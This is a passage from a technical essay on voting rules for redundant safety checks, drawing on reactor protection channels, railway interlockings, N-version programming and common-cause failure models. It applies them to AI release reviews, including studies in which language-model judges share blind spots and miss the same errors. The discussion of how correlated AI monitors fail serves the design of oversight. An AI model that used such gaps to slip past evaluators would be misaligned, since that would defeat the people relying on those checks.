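The comparison with human pairs is useful, but the paper calls the 5% limit "predefined" without explaining why it is 5% instead of 3% or 10%. The paper also uses the same symbol for the AI–human inconsistency rate (2.8%) and for the difference between that rate and the human–human rate (−0.2 percentage points), so it is unclear which one the limit applies to. A 5% limit on the rate would allow AI–human pairs to be inconsistent up to 5% of the time, while a limit of five percentage points on the difference would allow up to 8%. The sample is also small. If each bid gave a single yes-or-no comparison, a 95% confidence interval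 around 2.8% would extend slightly above 5%, although the paper reports that its own analysis stayed within the limit. Even a low rate of disagreement does not show that either reviewer is right.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) measured errors directly by simulating thousands of a two-legged robot's emergency stops and recording which ones failed. A running robot may fall if it tries to stop upright. Their controller tries an upright stop only if two estimators both approve it on five consecutive readings. One estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and the other how close the robot is to falling. Otherwise, the robot switches to a fallback that damps its joints. The dangerous error is a false approval, in which the controller attempts an upright stop that fails.

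To limit false approvals to 5%, the researchers used a *conformal* method, which sets the threshold by ranking past cases. Suppose a single estimator scores each stop, and 99 recorded stops failed. The threshold is the fifth-highest score among those failures. If a new failure comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, whatever the distribution of scores.

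On separate test data, the thresholds from this method approved 4.1% of the stops that failed and 91.3% of those that succeeded. The researchers used the method only to check the thresholds they deployed, which they had tuned by hand. Those approved 31 of 797 failing stops, or 3.9%.

A conformal limit holds only on average, and the robot's controller still approved about 11% of failing stops at speeds of one metre per second or more. The method also needs at least 19 recorded failures to set a 5% limit and at least 999 to set a 0.1% limit, so it can't set a strict limit for disasters that have rarely or never happened.

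Limiting false approvals did not reduce the worst outcomes either. Catastrophic damage occurred in 1.69% of simulated runs with the full controller and 1.42% when the robot always tried to stop upright, a small difference that may partly be chance. Limiting one kind of error does not account for the damage the alternative can cause. Here the alternative was the fallback, and a robot that always used it suffered catastrophic damage in 5.43% of runs.

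### When nobody knows the probabilities or the costs

The expected-cost rule requires estimates of how likely a candidate is to be unsafe and how much harm it would do, and both may be unavailable. Past failures of an established machine give some idea of how often candidates are unsafe, but a new type of AI model may have no such record, and the worst outcomes may never have occurred. The formula can then be made to support either decision, because a developer who wants to release the system can assume a tiny probability of danger and an opponent can assume enormous harm.

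One reply is to use ranges, because many decisions do not depend on exact values. Suppose an operator knows only that between 0.5% and 5% of candidates are unsafe. With the three checks in the running example, the two-objection rule gives the lowest expected harm across that whole range if a miss is between about 6 and 95 times as harmful as a false stop. The one-objection rule does so if a miss is between about 1,000 and 16,000 times as harmful. Between 95 and 1,000, the choice depends on the true share of unsafe candidates, so a better estimate of that share would be worth getting. The checks' error rates also need ranges. If each check missed 20% of unsafe systems instead of 10%, the figure of 246 would drop to 69.

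Even large uncertainty about how bad a miss is can have only a modest effect on how much evidence is needed. If a miss is as bad as a million false stops, a candidate in the running example needs five passes and no objections before it should run. If a miss is as bad as ten million false stops, the candidate needs six passes. Each pass divides the odds by 9.5, so a tenfold error in the estimate changes the requirement by about one pass. This works only if the checks are independent, and ranges are of little help when the estimates differ by a factor of a billion.

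The operator can also set a ceiling on one error and then make the other as rare as possible, an approach named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. This requires no estimate of the prior probability that a system is unsafe or of how serious each error is. The version that Viswanathan and Varshney describe limits false alarms and minimises misses, but an operator whose main concern is safety would do the reverse. If the ceiling on misses is 1%, the two-objection rule fails because it misses 2.8% of unsafe systems. The one-objection rule meets the ceiling because it misses 0.1%, but it stops 14.3% of safe systems.

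In theory, the operator could use up the rest of the allowance for misses by stopping a random two-thirds of the systems that draw a single objection. This would raise misses to exactly 1% and lower false stops to 9.75%. But few people would want to defend a safety decision made at random, and finer scores from the checks would serve the same purpose.

Setting a ceiling on the miss rate still involves a judgement about how bad each error is, though a less visible one. In the running example, weighing the two errors favours the one-objection rule only if a miss is at least 246 times as bad as a false stop. The ceiling also does not limit the number of misses, which grows with the number of unsafe candidates. And the operator has to show that the checks meet it. To be 95% confident that a rule misses no more than 1% of unsafe systems, the operator would have to test it on about 300 systems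 known to be unsafe and see it catch every one.

A regulator may know more about a developer's incentives than about its product. Tetenov (2014) considers a regulator that does not want to assume a prior probability that a product works, and companies that know whether their own products work. The recommended limit on the probability of approving an ineffective product is the company's cost of testing divided by its profit from approval. If a trial costs $50 million and approval of a useless drug would earn $2 billion, the limit is 2.5%. A company that knows its drug is useless then gains nothing on average by running the trial. The argument depends on companies knowing the truth in advance, so it gives less protection against a danger that the developer has also failed to notice.

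For the most serious hazards, an organisation can give a single check a veto. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) describes AI release requirements under which failing one critical check is enough to block deployment. The paper also notes that sometimes no available option meets everyone's minimum standard. The right response then is to change the options, for example by adding safeguards, rather than keep looking for a compromise.

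Weighing the harm from each kind of error can justify giving every check a veto when each covers a different hazard. Suppose only one check tests for a particular hazard, which 2% of candidates have. Its objection raises the probability of that hazard to 27%, so stopping is the better choice if a miss is more than 2.7 times as harmful as a false stop. Passes from the other checks do not change this. If ten checks all test for the same hazard, nine passes would outweigh one objection unless a miss were about 1.7 billion times as harmful as a false stop, provided the nine passes are independent evidence.

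## What if the checks share the same blind spots?

The error formulas hold only if the checks make their mistakes independently. In the running example, three independent checks have a 0.1% chance of all missing the same unsafe system. If the checks always miss the same systems, the chance is 10%, and the second and third checks add nothing. Real checks usually fall in between.

### Common causes in the formulas

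Reliability engineers often use the *beta-factor model*, in which a fraction β of a component's failures comes from causes that disable all the redundant copies at once, and the rest affects each copy independently. Suppose each of three gas detectors misses one leak in 1,000. If the failures were independent, all three would miss the same leak one time in a billion. If β is 10%, all three miss about one leak in 10,000, because shared causes alone have probability 0.1 × 0.001. Adding a fourth detector of the same kind would not change that figure, because the shared causes would disable it too.

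*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimates β from about 12,000 maintenance records at six oil and gas installations. It recommends values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where a 2013 industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. Earlier calculations for redundant equipment may therefore have been too optimistic. The new values are averages, and some installations recorded no common-cause failures for certain equipment while others recorded a great many. The estimate also depends on how analysts convert events into β. For shutdown valves, 68 of 279 dangerous hidden failures, or 24%, belonged to a common-cause event, but the recommended β is 12%.

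Prifti and colleagues use a similar model for verdicts. With probability ρ (rho), all the checks act as one and are right or wrong together. Otherwise they act independently. If each check misses a share *b* of unsafe systems, then:

Chance that all n checks miss = bⁿ + ρ × (b − bⁿ)

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between the errors of any two checks. In the running example, a correlation of 0.2 raises the chance that all three checks miss from 0.1% to about 2.1% (0.001 + 0.2 × 0.099). The last column of the table assumes the same correlation on safe systems.

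| Correlation | All three checks miss | Unsafe systems that pass all three, out of 200 | After three passes, stopping pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 42,000 false stops |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 4.2 | 2,060 false stops |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 10.1 | 880 false stops |
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 466 false stops |

The two-objection rule also gets worse at a correlation of 0.2, with misses rising from 2.8% to 4.2% and false stops from 0.7% to 1.6%. But requiring one objection is still better than requiring two only if a miss is more than 246 times as bad as a false stop. If the checks are perfectly correlated, they always agree, so every counting rule gives the same result.

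Correlation mainly weakens unanimous approval as evidence that a system is safe. Even if a miss is as bad as a million false stops, five passes are enough to run a system when the checks are independent, but no number is enough when their correlation is 0.2. At that correlation, 2.0% of unsafe systems would still pass all ten checks, so going from three checks to ten under a one-objection rule prevents fewer than 0.2 misses and stops about 2,030 more safe systems.

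Operators rarely know ρ. Prifti and colleagues suggest using the highest plausible value, because the chance that every check misses always rises with ρ. In practice, a common cause may affect only some of the checks, as when two frozen sensors outvote a working third. Neither model covers that case.

### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and a majority vote chooses the output. Its supporters expected people who worked separately to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this expectation on programs written by 27 students at two US universities.

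The students, who were told not to discuss the work, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already come through several million tests. A fault that the 28th program shared with the others would have gone unnoticed, so the experiment could only understate the number of shared failures.

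The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were mathematical errors. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Students at both universities made such mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

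Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is no guarantee for a particular system.

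The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In the passages that Knight and Leveson quote, they object that the students followed a casual process, that the problem was small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cite a UCLA study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

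Knight and Leveson replied that voting compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same inputs. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested this. Identical faults are a poor measure of it, because the cosine mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, while other programs failed together from seemingly unrelated faults. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the designs to differ.

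The critics had a point that a small student exercise can't show how professional teams would perform, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they used. But a NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. It used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's, and Kelly was in the group that reported it. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called it debatable how strongly faults correlate in general.

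### Why separate work fails together

People who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into a formula. For each input, let θ (theta) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

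Chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs almost never are equally hard, so separately written programs will normally fail together more often than the first term alone would suggest.

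Suppose 10% of unsafe systems are hard to recognise, and each check misses half of these but only about 5.6% of the others. Each check then misses 10% overall. Two checks both miss 2.8%, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Three checks all miss about 1.3%, and ten checks all miss about 0.01%.

With the same correlation, the earlier formula gave 2.1% for three checks and 2.0% for ten. The results differ because that formula describes a complete blind spot, in which 2% of unsafe systems are undetectable by any check. Adding checks helps catch systems that are hard to recognise, but not these undetectable ones. The operator cannot determine which problem they have from the correlation between pairs of checks.

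Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two sets of difficulties, which can be negative. If the second check in the example used another method and a different 10% of unsafe systems were hard for it, only 0.8% would get past both checks, fewer than if the checks failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues consider it ideal for one version to be especially unlikely to fail where the other is likely to.

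### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it easy to add another version of a program or another reviewer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again for this reason. The extra versions add little reliability if the models that produce them make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the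 company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Comparing two models' agreement with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong answers are common to almost all models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for each pair, which accounts for how often the two models are wrong and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. Agreement above that baseline is specific to the pair. This is a good way to find two models that are unusually alike, but an operator shouldn't ignore the agreement it subtracts, since a mistake that every model makes will get past the whole panel.

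Kim and colleagues also tested the most accurate model from each company as a judge, marking another model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they had also given. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using known answers to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it assesses. Matching multiple-choice answers is much simpler than judging whether a model is safe, so the errors may be larger or smaller in safety judgments.

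The judges that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback also appear to have shared blind spots. If 14 judges each caught 25% of the invalid feedback independently, a majority of eight or more would catch only about 1% of it. The actual majority caught 19.2%, which suggests that the judges tended to catch and miss the same invalid feedback.

When models share errors, a majority vote can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models among the 15 may account for some of that gap. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right. An operator with similar checks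 has good reason to investigate a lone objection before outvoting it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3, though these come from earlier research on other questions. A surprising outcome also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned separately. If three safety checks each missed 10% of unsafe systems and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, all three would miss the same 7.7% of unsafe systems, which is hardly better than using one check.

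None of these figures directly estimates ρ for safety checks. The multiple-choice studies mostly measure whether two wrong models give the same wrong answer. Two wrong checks with yes-or-no verdicts always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same system. The studies do show that models from different companies share many misconceptions, and an operator has no good evidence for assuming that they are independent.

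### What agreement statistics leave out

Evaluators often report how well their judges agree, using a statistic that corrects for chance. The best known is *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because checks that pass nearly every candidate will mostly agree even if they assess nothing. In the running example, each check objects to 6.7% of candidates. Two checks that each objected to 6.7% at random would agree on 87.5% of candidates (0.067² + 0.933²). The actual checks agree on 90.3%, so kappa is only 0.23.

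That usually counts as weak agreement, yet these checks are fairly accurate and make their mistakes independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, with the same error rates, kappa would rise to 0.38. If they always erred together, kappa would be 1. The chance that three such checks all miss an unsafe system would also rise, from 0.1% with independent errors to 2.1% with a correlation of 0.2 and 10% if they always erred together. An organisation that selects checks for high agreement may therefore end up with a less safe set.

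Kappa can't reveal shared errors because it compares the checks' verdicts with each other, not with the truth. If two checks disagree on 9.7% of candidates, their error rates must average at least 4.8%, but the average could be much higher because both checks can be wrong when they agree.

To measure shared error, evaluators need cases with known answers, so that they can calculate kappa on whether each verdict was right or wrong instead of on the verdicts. For two checks with equal miss rates, kappa on unsafe systems equals the correlation ρ. Estimating it reliably takes many known failures. Out of 200 unsafe systems, two independent checks that each miss 10% would both miss about two, and two checks with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.2 would both miss about 5.6, a difference that chance can easily obscure. For software that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli argue in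 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence.

### Making checks more independent

Knight and Leveson's students worked separately but still made the same mistakes, so designers also have to vary what causes the mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues describe projects that do this by giving each team different tools or a different programming language. A stronger measure is to have each check use a different principle and different data, as when an aircraft carries instruments that estimate altitude in physically different ways. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes nuclear protection systems in which several different channels read plant data separately, and any one of them can trigger a shutdown. Lu recommends similar variety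 in the models, evidence and methods used to supervise AI agents, although this requires more computing and human review and slows decisions.

A less accurate check can be the better addition if it errs on different systems. Suppose an operator has one check that misses 10% of unsafe systems. Adding a second check that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, would leave 2.8% that both miss. Adding an independent check that misses 20% would leave only 2%. Operators face this choice when they assemble panels of AI judges, because more accurate models share more of their errors, as Kim and colleagues found. Choosing the highest-scoring model from each company may lose much of the diversity the operator wanted.

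Testing can also make checks more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If every version goes through the same tests, the remaining faults are the ones those tests cannot detect.

Using different equipment doesn't protect against a mistake by the people who maintain all of it. Hauge and colleagues group common causes of failure into design, environment, and operation and maintenance, and the last group includes procedures and training. A technician who miscalibrates every sensor disables them all, whatever principle each one works on. A shared manager or source of funding could have a similar effect on human reviewers. If two reviewers expect to lose future work after an objection, both will be more reluctant to object, even if they use different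 methods. This is an inference from how common causes work, not a measured effect, but it is one reason it matters that AI evaluators are independent of developers.

Separation can also make some errors harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the work separate would have limited the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students could ask about the specification in writing, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the correction. Reviewers can make a similar compromise by sharing corrections to the evidence but not their opinions of it.

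An easier measure is to record each verdict, with its reasons, before anyone sees the others. If a second reviewer adopts the first one's verdict in one case out of five and judges independently in the rest, that alone creates a correlation of 0.2 and raises the chance that both miss from 1% to 2.8%. Viswanathan and Varshney found that a second detector can benefit from the first one's verdict, but their result assumes that the second detector gives that verdict exactly the right weight, which people may not do. Reviewers can still confer and change their minds afterwards, as long as their first verdicts stay on record. Without those, nobody can later work out how often the reviewers would have made the same mistake on their own.

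## Which systems shut down when redundant channels disagree?

Nuclear reactors, railways and process plants such as refineries have a safe state, so their designers can let redundant channels stop them automatically. Whether one disagreeing channel is enough to stop the system depends mainly on how many others are working. A railway signalling system with two computers stops trains whenever their outputs differ, while a reactor with four working channels keeps running if only one of them signals a shutdown.

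### Four channels in a reactor

A reactor protection system *trips* (shuts down) the reactor by cutting the power that holds the control rods out of the core, so that they drop in. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual *Reactor Protection System* (2008) explains why reactors designed by Combustion Engineering have four channels for this.

With a single channel, a sensor failure that prevents a trip leaves the reactor unprotected. With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, one false signal causes a needless shutdown, and testing one channel leaves only the other in service. Three channels can withstand one failure of either kind if a shutdown requires signals from two of them. But to test one of the three, technicians put it in its tripped state, so during the test a signal from either of the others shuts down the reactor. With a fourth channel, they can instead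 *bypass* the one under test, which removes it from the vote, and a shutdown still requires signals from two of the other three.

The channels vote separately on each of ten conditions, and the vote on any one condition can shut down the reactor. In one of the NRC manual's examples, a steam generator slowly leaks steam into the containment building. Channel A detects high pressure in the building, and channel C then detects low pressure in the steam generator. The reactor keeps running because the two signals concern different conditions. It shuts down when channel D also detects low pressure in the steam generator.

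The reactor also trips if the protection system loses all power. Each of the four channels has its own power supply, so losing one supply neither causes a trip nor prevents one. After that loss, however, a signal from any one of the other three channels is enough to trip the reactor.

When one of a reactor's four protection channels fails, operators can trip it, which counts as a vote to shut down, or bypass it, which leaves it out of the vote. The NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation* (2004), which explains the standard operating limits for Combustion Engineering plants, gives them one hour to do one or the other. If they bypass the channel, the plant can run on the other three until its next cold shutdown, and they must repair the channel before starting up again. If a second channel fails, they have an hour to bypass one of the two and trip the other. If a third fails,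 the plant must shut down. The NRC published a fifth revision of these documents, *Standard Technical Specifications*, in 2021, so some details may have changed.

The table applies the running example's error rates to these arrangements. Real reactor channels are far more reliable, but the arrangements would compare similarly.

| Channels out of service | Remaining stop rule | False stop rate | Miss rate |
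|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two out of four | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| One, bypassed | Two out of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| One, tripped | One out of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| One bypassed, one tripped | One out of two | 9.75% | 1% |
| Two, neither able to object | Two out of two | 0.25% | 19% |

The last row shows why operators have to trip the second broken channel. If they left it untripped, the system would shut down only when both remaining channels tripped, and the miss rate would be about 50 times that of the intact system. The plant's safety analysis does not allow for this. At one US plant, a channel that staff remove from service counts as tripped unless they bypass it, according to *FSAR Chapter 7*, part of the plant's safety analysis report. Forgetting the bypass therefore makes a false stop more likely, not a miss.

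Digital systems can change their own voting rule when they detect faults. Tyrväinen and Porthin's *Probabilistic risk model of digital reactor protection system* (2018) models a fictional reactor whose rule changes from two out of four to two out of three, and then to one out of two. A third detected fault triggers the safety function. Changing the rule helps only with faults that the system detects. For one communication module, the model's invented failure data give a 0.23% chance that it has an undetected failure and a 0.004% chance that it has a detected failure awaiting repair.

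A shorter time limit for tripping a broken channel isn't necessarily safer, because a needless trip can itself start an accident. The NRC's *Issue 112* considers a proposal to let Westinghouse reactors test channels less often and leave a broken one untripped for six hours instead of one. The NRC expected the change to cause more core-melt accidents from reactors failing to shut down when they should, but fewer from needless trips.

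Plants must also satisfy the NRC that their channels are physically and electrically independent before they can take full advantage of having four channels. This independence helps prevent a fire or short circuit from disabling several at once.

### Two or three computers on a railway

A railway *interlocking* prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, such as sending two trains onto the same stretch of track. In a common design, two computers receive the same information about the positions of trains and points, and each works out which signals can safely show green. A comparator allows a green signal only if both computers command it. If they disagree, the signal shows red.

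This is a one-out-of-two stop rule, so a fault in either computer is enough to delay trains. With a third computer, the system can exclude the one that disagrees and let the other two control the signals. If those two then disagree, the signals turn red. Rockwell Automation's *Trusted TMR Processor*, a controller for process plants, follows a similar sequence, which Rockwell calls "3-2-0". It runs on three channels, then on two, and then shuts down.

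The third computer keeps trains running but makes the system less safe. Three computers form three pairs, so if mistakes are rare and independent, one of those pairs is about three times as likely to agree on a wrong green signal as the only pair in a two-computer system.

Under the US rail rules in *49 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 236*, if a hidden fault could combine with a second fault to cause a serious hazard, the system must detect the second fault and reach a known safe state "before falsely activating any physical appliance". A comparator that checks each command before it reaches the signal can meet this requirement, but one that checks afterwards may be too late. The rules also forbid a safety analysis from assuming that failures are independent where a common-mode failure exists.

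An interlocking can be fail-safe without a second computer. *Fail Safe Microprocessor Interlocking* describes a single-processor system that relies on diversity within its calculations and on checks of each processing cycle.

### Spurious trip rates in process plants

Process plants use *safety instrumented functions*. Each is a set of sensors, logic units and valves that responds to one hazard, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Most of these functions shut the plant down if they lose power or certain parts fail. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) notes that this fail-safe design also makes them prone to needless shutdowns.

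The international standard IEC 61511 requires the designer to specify a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each function, as Ye (2020) explains in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. This requirement belongs to the safety specification partly because operators may bypass a function they no longer trust. The standard gives no formula for calculating the rate.

Ye derives one. Let λ (lambda) be the number of spurious failures per channel per year, β the fraction of them that come from common causes, and R the repair time in years. If one objection out of n is enough to stop the plant, the rate is simply n × λ. If stopping takes two or more objections:

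Spurious trips per year = k × C(n, k) × ((1 − β) × λ)ᵏ × Rᵏ⁻¹ + β × λ

Suppose each channel fails spuriously 0.1 times a year, 10% of those failures have common causes, and repairs take eight hours, or about 0.0009 years. A one-out-of-two rule then trips the system 0.2 times a year, or once every five years.

Under a two-out-of-three rule, independent failures cause a trip only if a second channel fails while technicians are repairing the first. Each channel fails independently 0.09 times a year, so one of the three does so 0.27 times a year. The chance that either of the others fails during the eight-hour (0.0009-year) repair is 2 × 0.09 × 0.0009, or about 0.00016. Multiplying this by 0.27 gives about 0.00004 trips a year, or one every 22,500 years. Common causes add 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 trips a year. The total is about one trip per century, and common causes account for more than 99% of trips.

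Halving the share of common causes would halve this rate, but repairing channels faster would barely change it. Two-out-of-two and two-out-of-four rules also give about 0.01 trips a year.

Other published formulas give somewhat different results. The ones that Lundteigen and Rausand compare give 0.19 to 0.21 trips a year for one out of two, and 0.01 to 0.02 for two out of three. The formula that gives 0.19 counts a common cause that trips both channels as one shutdown instead of two. Lundteigen and Rausand call a similar result for three channels "slightly odd", because common causes then reduce the trip rate, but it is correct if the channels trip at the same moment. Ye also found a mistake in an industry guide, which did not convert a two-out-of-four rule for stopping into the matching rule for carrying on.

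The value of β probably adds more uncertainty than the choice of formula. Most estimates of β describe failures to stop when necessary, and needless stops can have different causes. For example, a stuck actuator may prevent a valve from closing in an emergency, but it will not make the valve close needlessly.

Ignoring common causes makes two-out-of-three voting look better at preventing false stops than it is. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* gives it a false stop rate about a thousandth of the one-out-of-two rate. These figures match the formulas with β, the share of failures that have a common cause, set to zero. If β were 10%, the two-out-of-three rate would be about a twentieth of the one-out-of-two rate. But common causes also narrow the gap in missed emergencies. With Kenexis' figures, two-out-of-three voting fails to respond to 0.43% of emergencies and one-out-of-two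 voting to 0.14%. With a β of 10%, these become about 0.68% and 0.45%.

A limit on spurious trips applies to the whole function, so the designer has to add up the rates for its sensors, logic and valves. Ye describes a function with three pressure sensors under a two-out-of-three rule, one logic unit, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. At the failure rates in the example, the sensors would cause 0.01 trips a year, the logic unit 0.1 and the valves 0.2. Better sensors would hardly reduce the total of 0.31.

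Some false shutdowns occur even though every component works. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector responding to a welder's flame. If several detectors are exposed to the same flame, they will all trigger, and requiring more alarms before a shutdown will not prevent it.

### When do two readings disagree?

Working sensors rarely agree exactly, but reactor protection systems mostly avoid this problem by comparing each reading with a fixed *setpoint* instead of with the other readings. Two channels can differ by several units without affecting the vote, as long as both are on the same side of the setpoint. Engineers place the setpoint some distance from the dangerous level to allow for sensor error, drift and signal delays.

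Operators still compare the channels with each other, about once every 12 hours under the NRC text. Plant staff set the acceptable difference based on the instruments' uncertainty. A larger difference does not trip the reactor, but staff investigate it because a channel may have drifted or failed. Once a day, staff also compare the measured reactor power with a separate calculation from the plant's heat balance, and adjust the instruments if the two differ by 2% or more.

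An automatic comparator needs two settings. The *tolerance band* is the largest difference that still counts as agreement, and the *persistence time* is how long a larger difference must last before the system reacts. Suppose a comparator checks two pressure sensors every second, and each sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 bar. With a tolerance band of 3 bar, healthy sensors would disagree in 3.4% of comparisons, or about 120 times an hour. If the comparator waits for five mismatches in a row, false alarms fall to about one every nine months. A sensor that reads 6 bar too high would still trigger an alarm after about five seconds on average.

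Widening the band to almost 8 bar, with no persistence time, would have the same effect on false alarms but make small faults much harder to detect. A sensor reading 3 bar too high would trigger an alarm after about 40 minutes with the wide band, compared with about one minute with the narrow band and five mismatches. These figures assume that each second's errors are independent of the previous second's. Waiting five seconds will not filter out a disturbance that lasts ten.

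A persistence time on the trip signal itself also delays real shutdowns. If pressure can rise 2 bar a second, a five-second wait allows it to rise another 10 bar. The designer then has to lower the setpoint by 10 bar to keep the same margin, and the lower setpoint can cause false stops.

The right persistence time also depends on what the system does while it waits. *Computer-based interlocking system*, a patent, describes a railway design whose computers do not run in step. A command reaches the equipment only after a computer has repeated it in two successive cycles. Rockwell Automation's *Output Voting* covers process controllers whose outputs freeze in their last state if two processors send different commands. A frozen valve cannot respond to an emergency, so the outputs can stay frozen only for a period called the PST. This abbreviation usually stands for process safety time, roughly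 how long a plant can go without protection before an accident becomes possible. If no valid command arrives by then, the outputs go to their shutdown state.

Counting faults over a longer period can reveal one that keeps clearing itself. In the plants that the NRC text covers, some protection computers restart automatically after a fault. One restart requires no action, but after three restarts within 12 hours, staff have 24 hours to test the computer.

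A setpoint can also move with the system's normal operation. The NRC manual describes a trip for sudden rises in reactor power, with a setpoint normally 10 percentage points above the current level. When operators raise power deliberately, an alarm sounds 4 points before the trip, and they press a button to raise the setpoint. When power falls, the setpoint follows it down automatically. Only loosening the limit therefore requires a person's approval.

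### Applying these rules to release decisions

A committee that decides whether to release a new product can also lose a channel. Suppose it stops a release if two of three reviewers object, and one reviewer does not finish in time. If it still requires two objections, it has a two-out-of-two rule and will release many more unsafe products. If it counts the missing review as an objection, it will wrongly stop many more safe ones. The committee should choose between these rules before anyone sees the other verdicts, and set a deadline for the missing review, as the NRC does for a broken channel.

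The committee can also count votes on each hazard separately, as the reactor does, so that one reviewer's objection about security and another's about reliability are not treated as two objections to the same thing. If each hazard has only one reviewer, a single objection has to be enough to hold up a release. Following IEC 61511, the committee could state in advance what share of safe releases it is willing to hold up.

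The very low spurious trip rates do not carry over to reviewers, because they depend on repairing each channel before another one fails. If repairs in the process plant example took a year instead of eight hours, independent failures would cause about 0.05 trips a year under the two-out-of-three rule, five times as many as common causes would. A reviewer's misunderstanding can last for years unnoticed. Reviewers also judge the same release, so their mistakes can combine even if they happen more than a few hours apart.

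Persistence times apply only partly to reviewers. A sensor takes a new reading every second, but a reviewer who looks again at the same evidence will often repeat the same judgement, as the AI judges did when they gave repeated verdicts. A delay is useful if it gives the reviewers time to collect new evidence.

Under the NRC text, reactor staff also test most channels every 92 days by feeding in an artificial signal and confirming that the channel trips at the right level. An organisation could test reviewers in a similar way with known unsafe cases. The trip level, or setpoint, would be harder to copy because engineers derive it from an analysis of what the reactor can withstand. For a new kind of product, reviewers may not even agree on what to measure.

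## What happens when stopping is itself dangerous?

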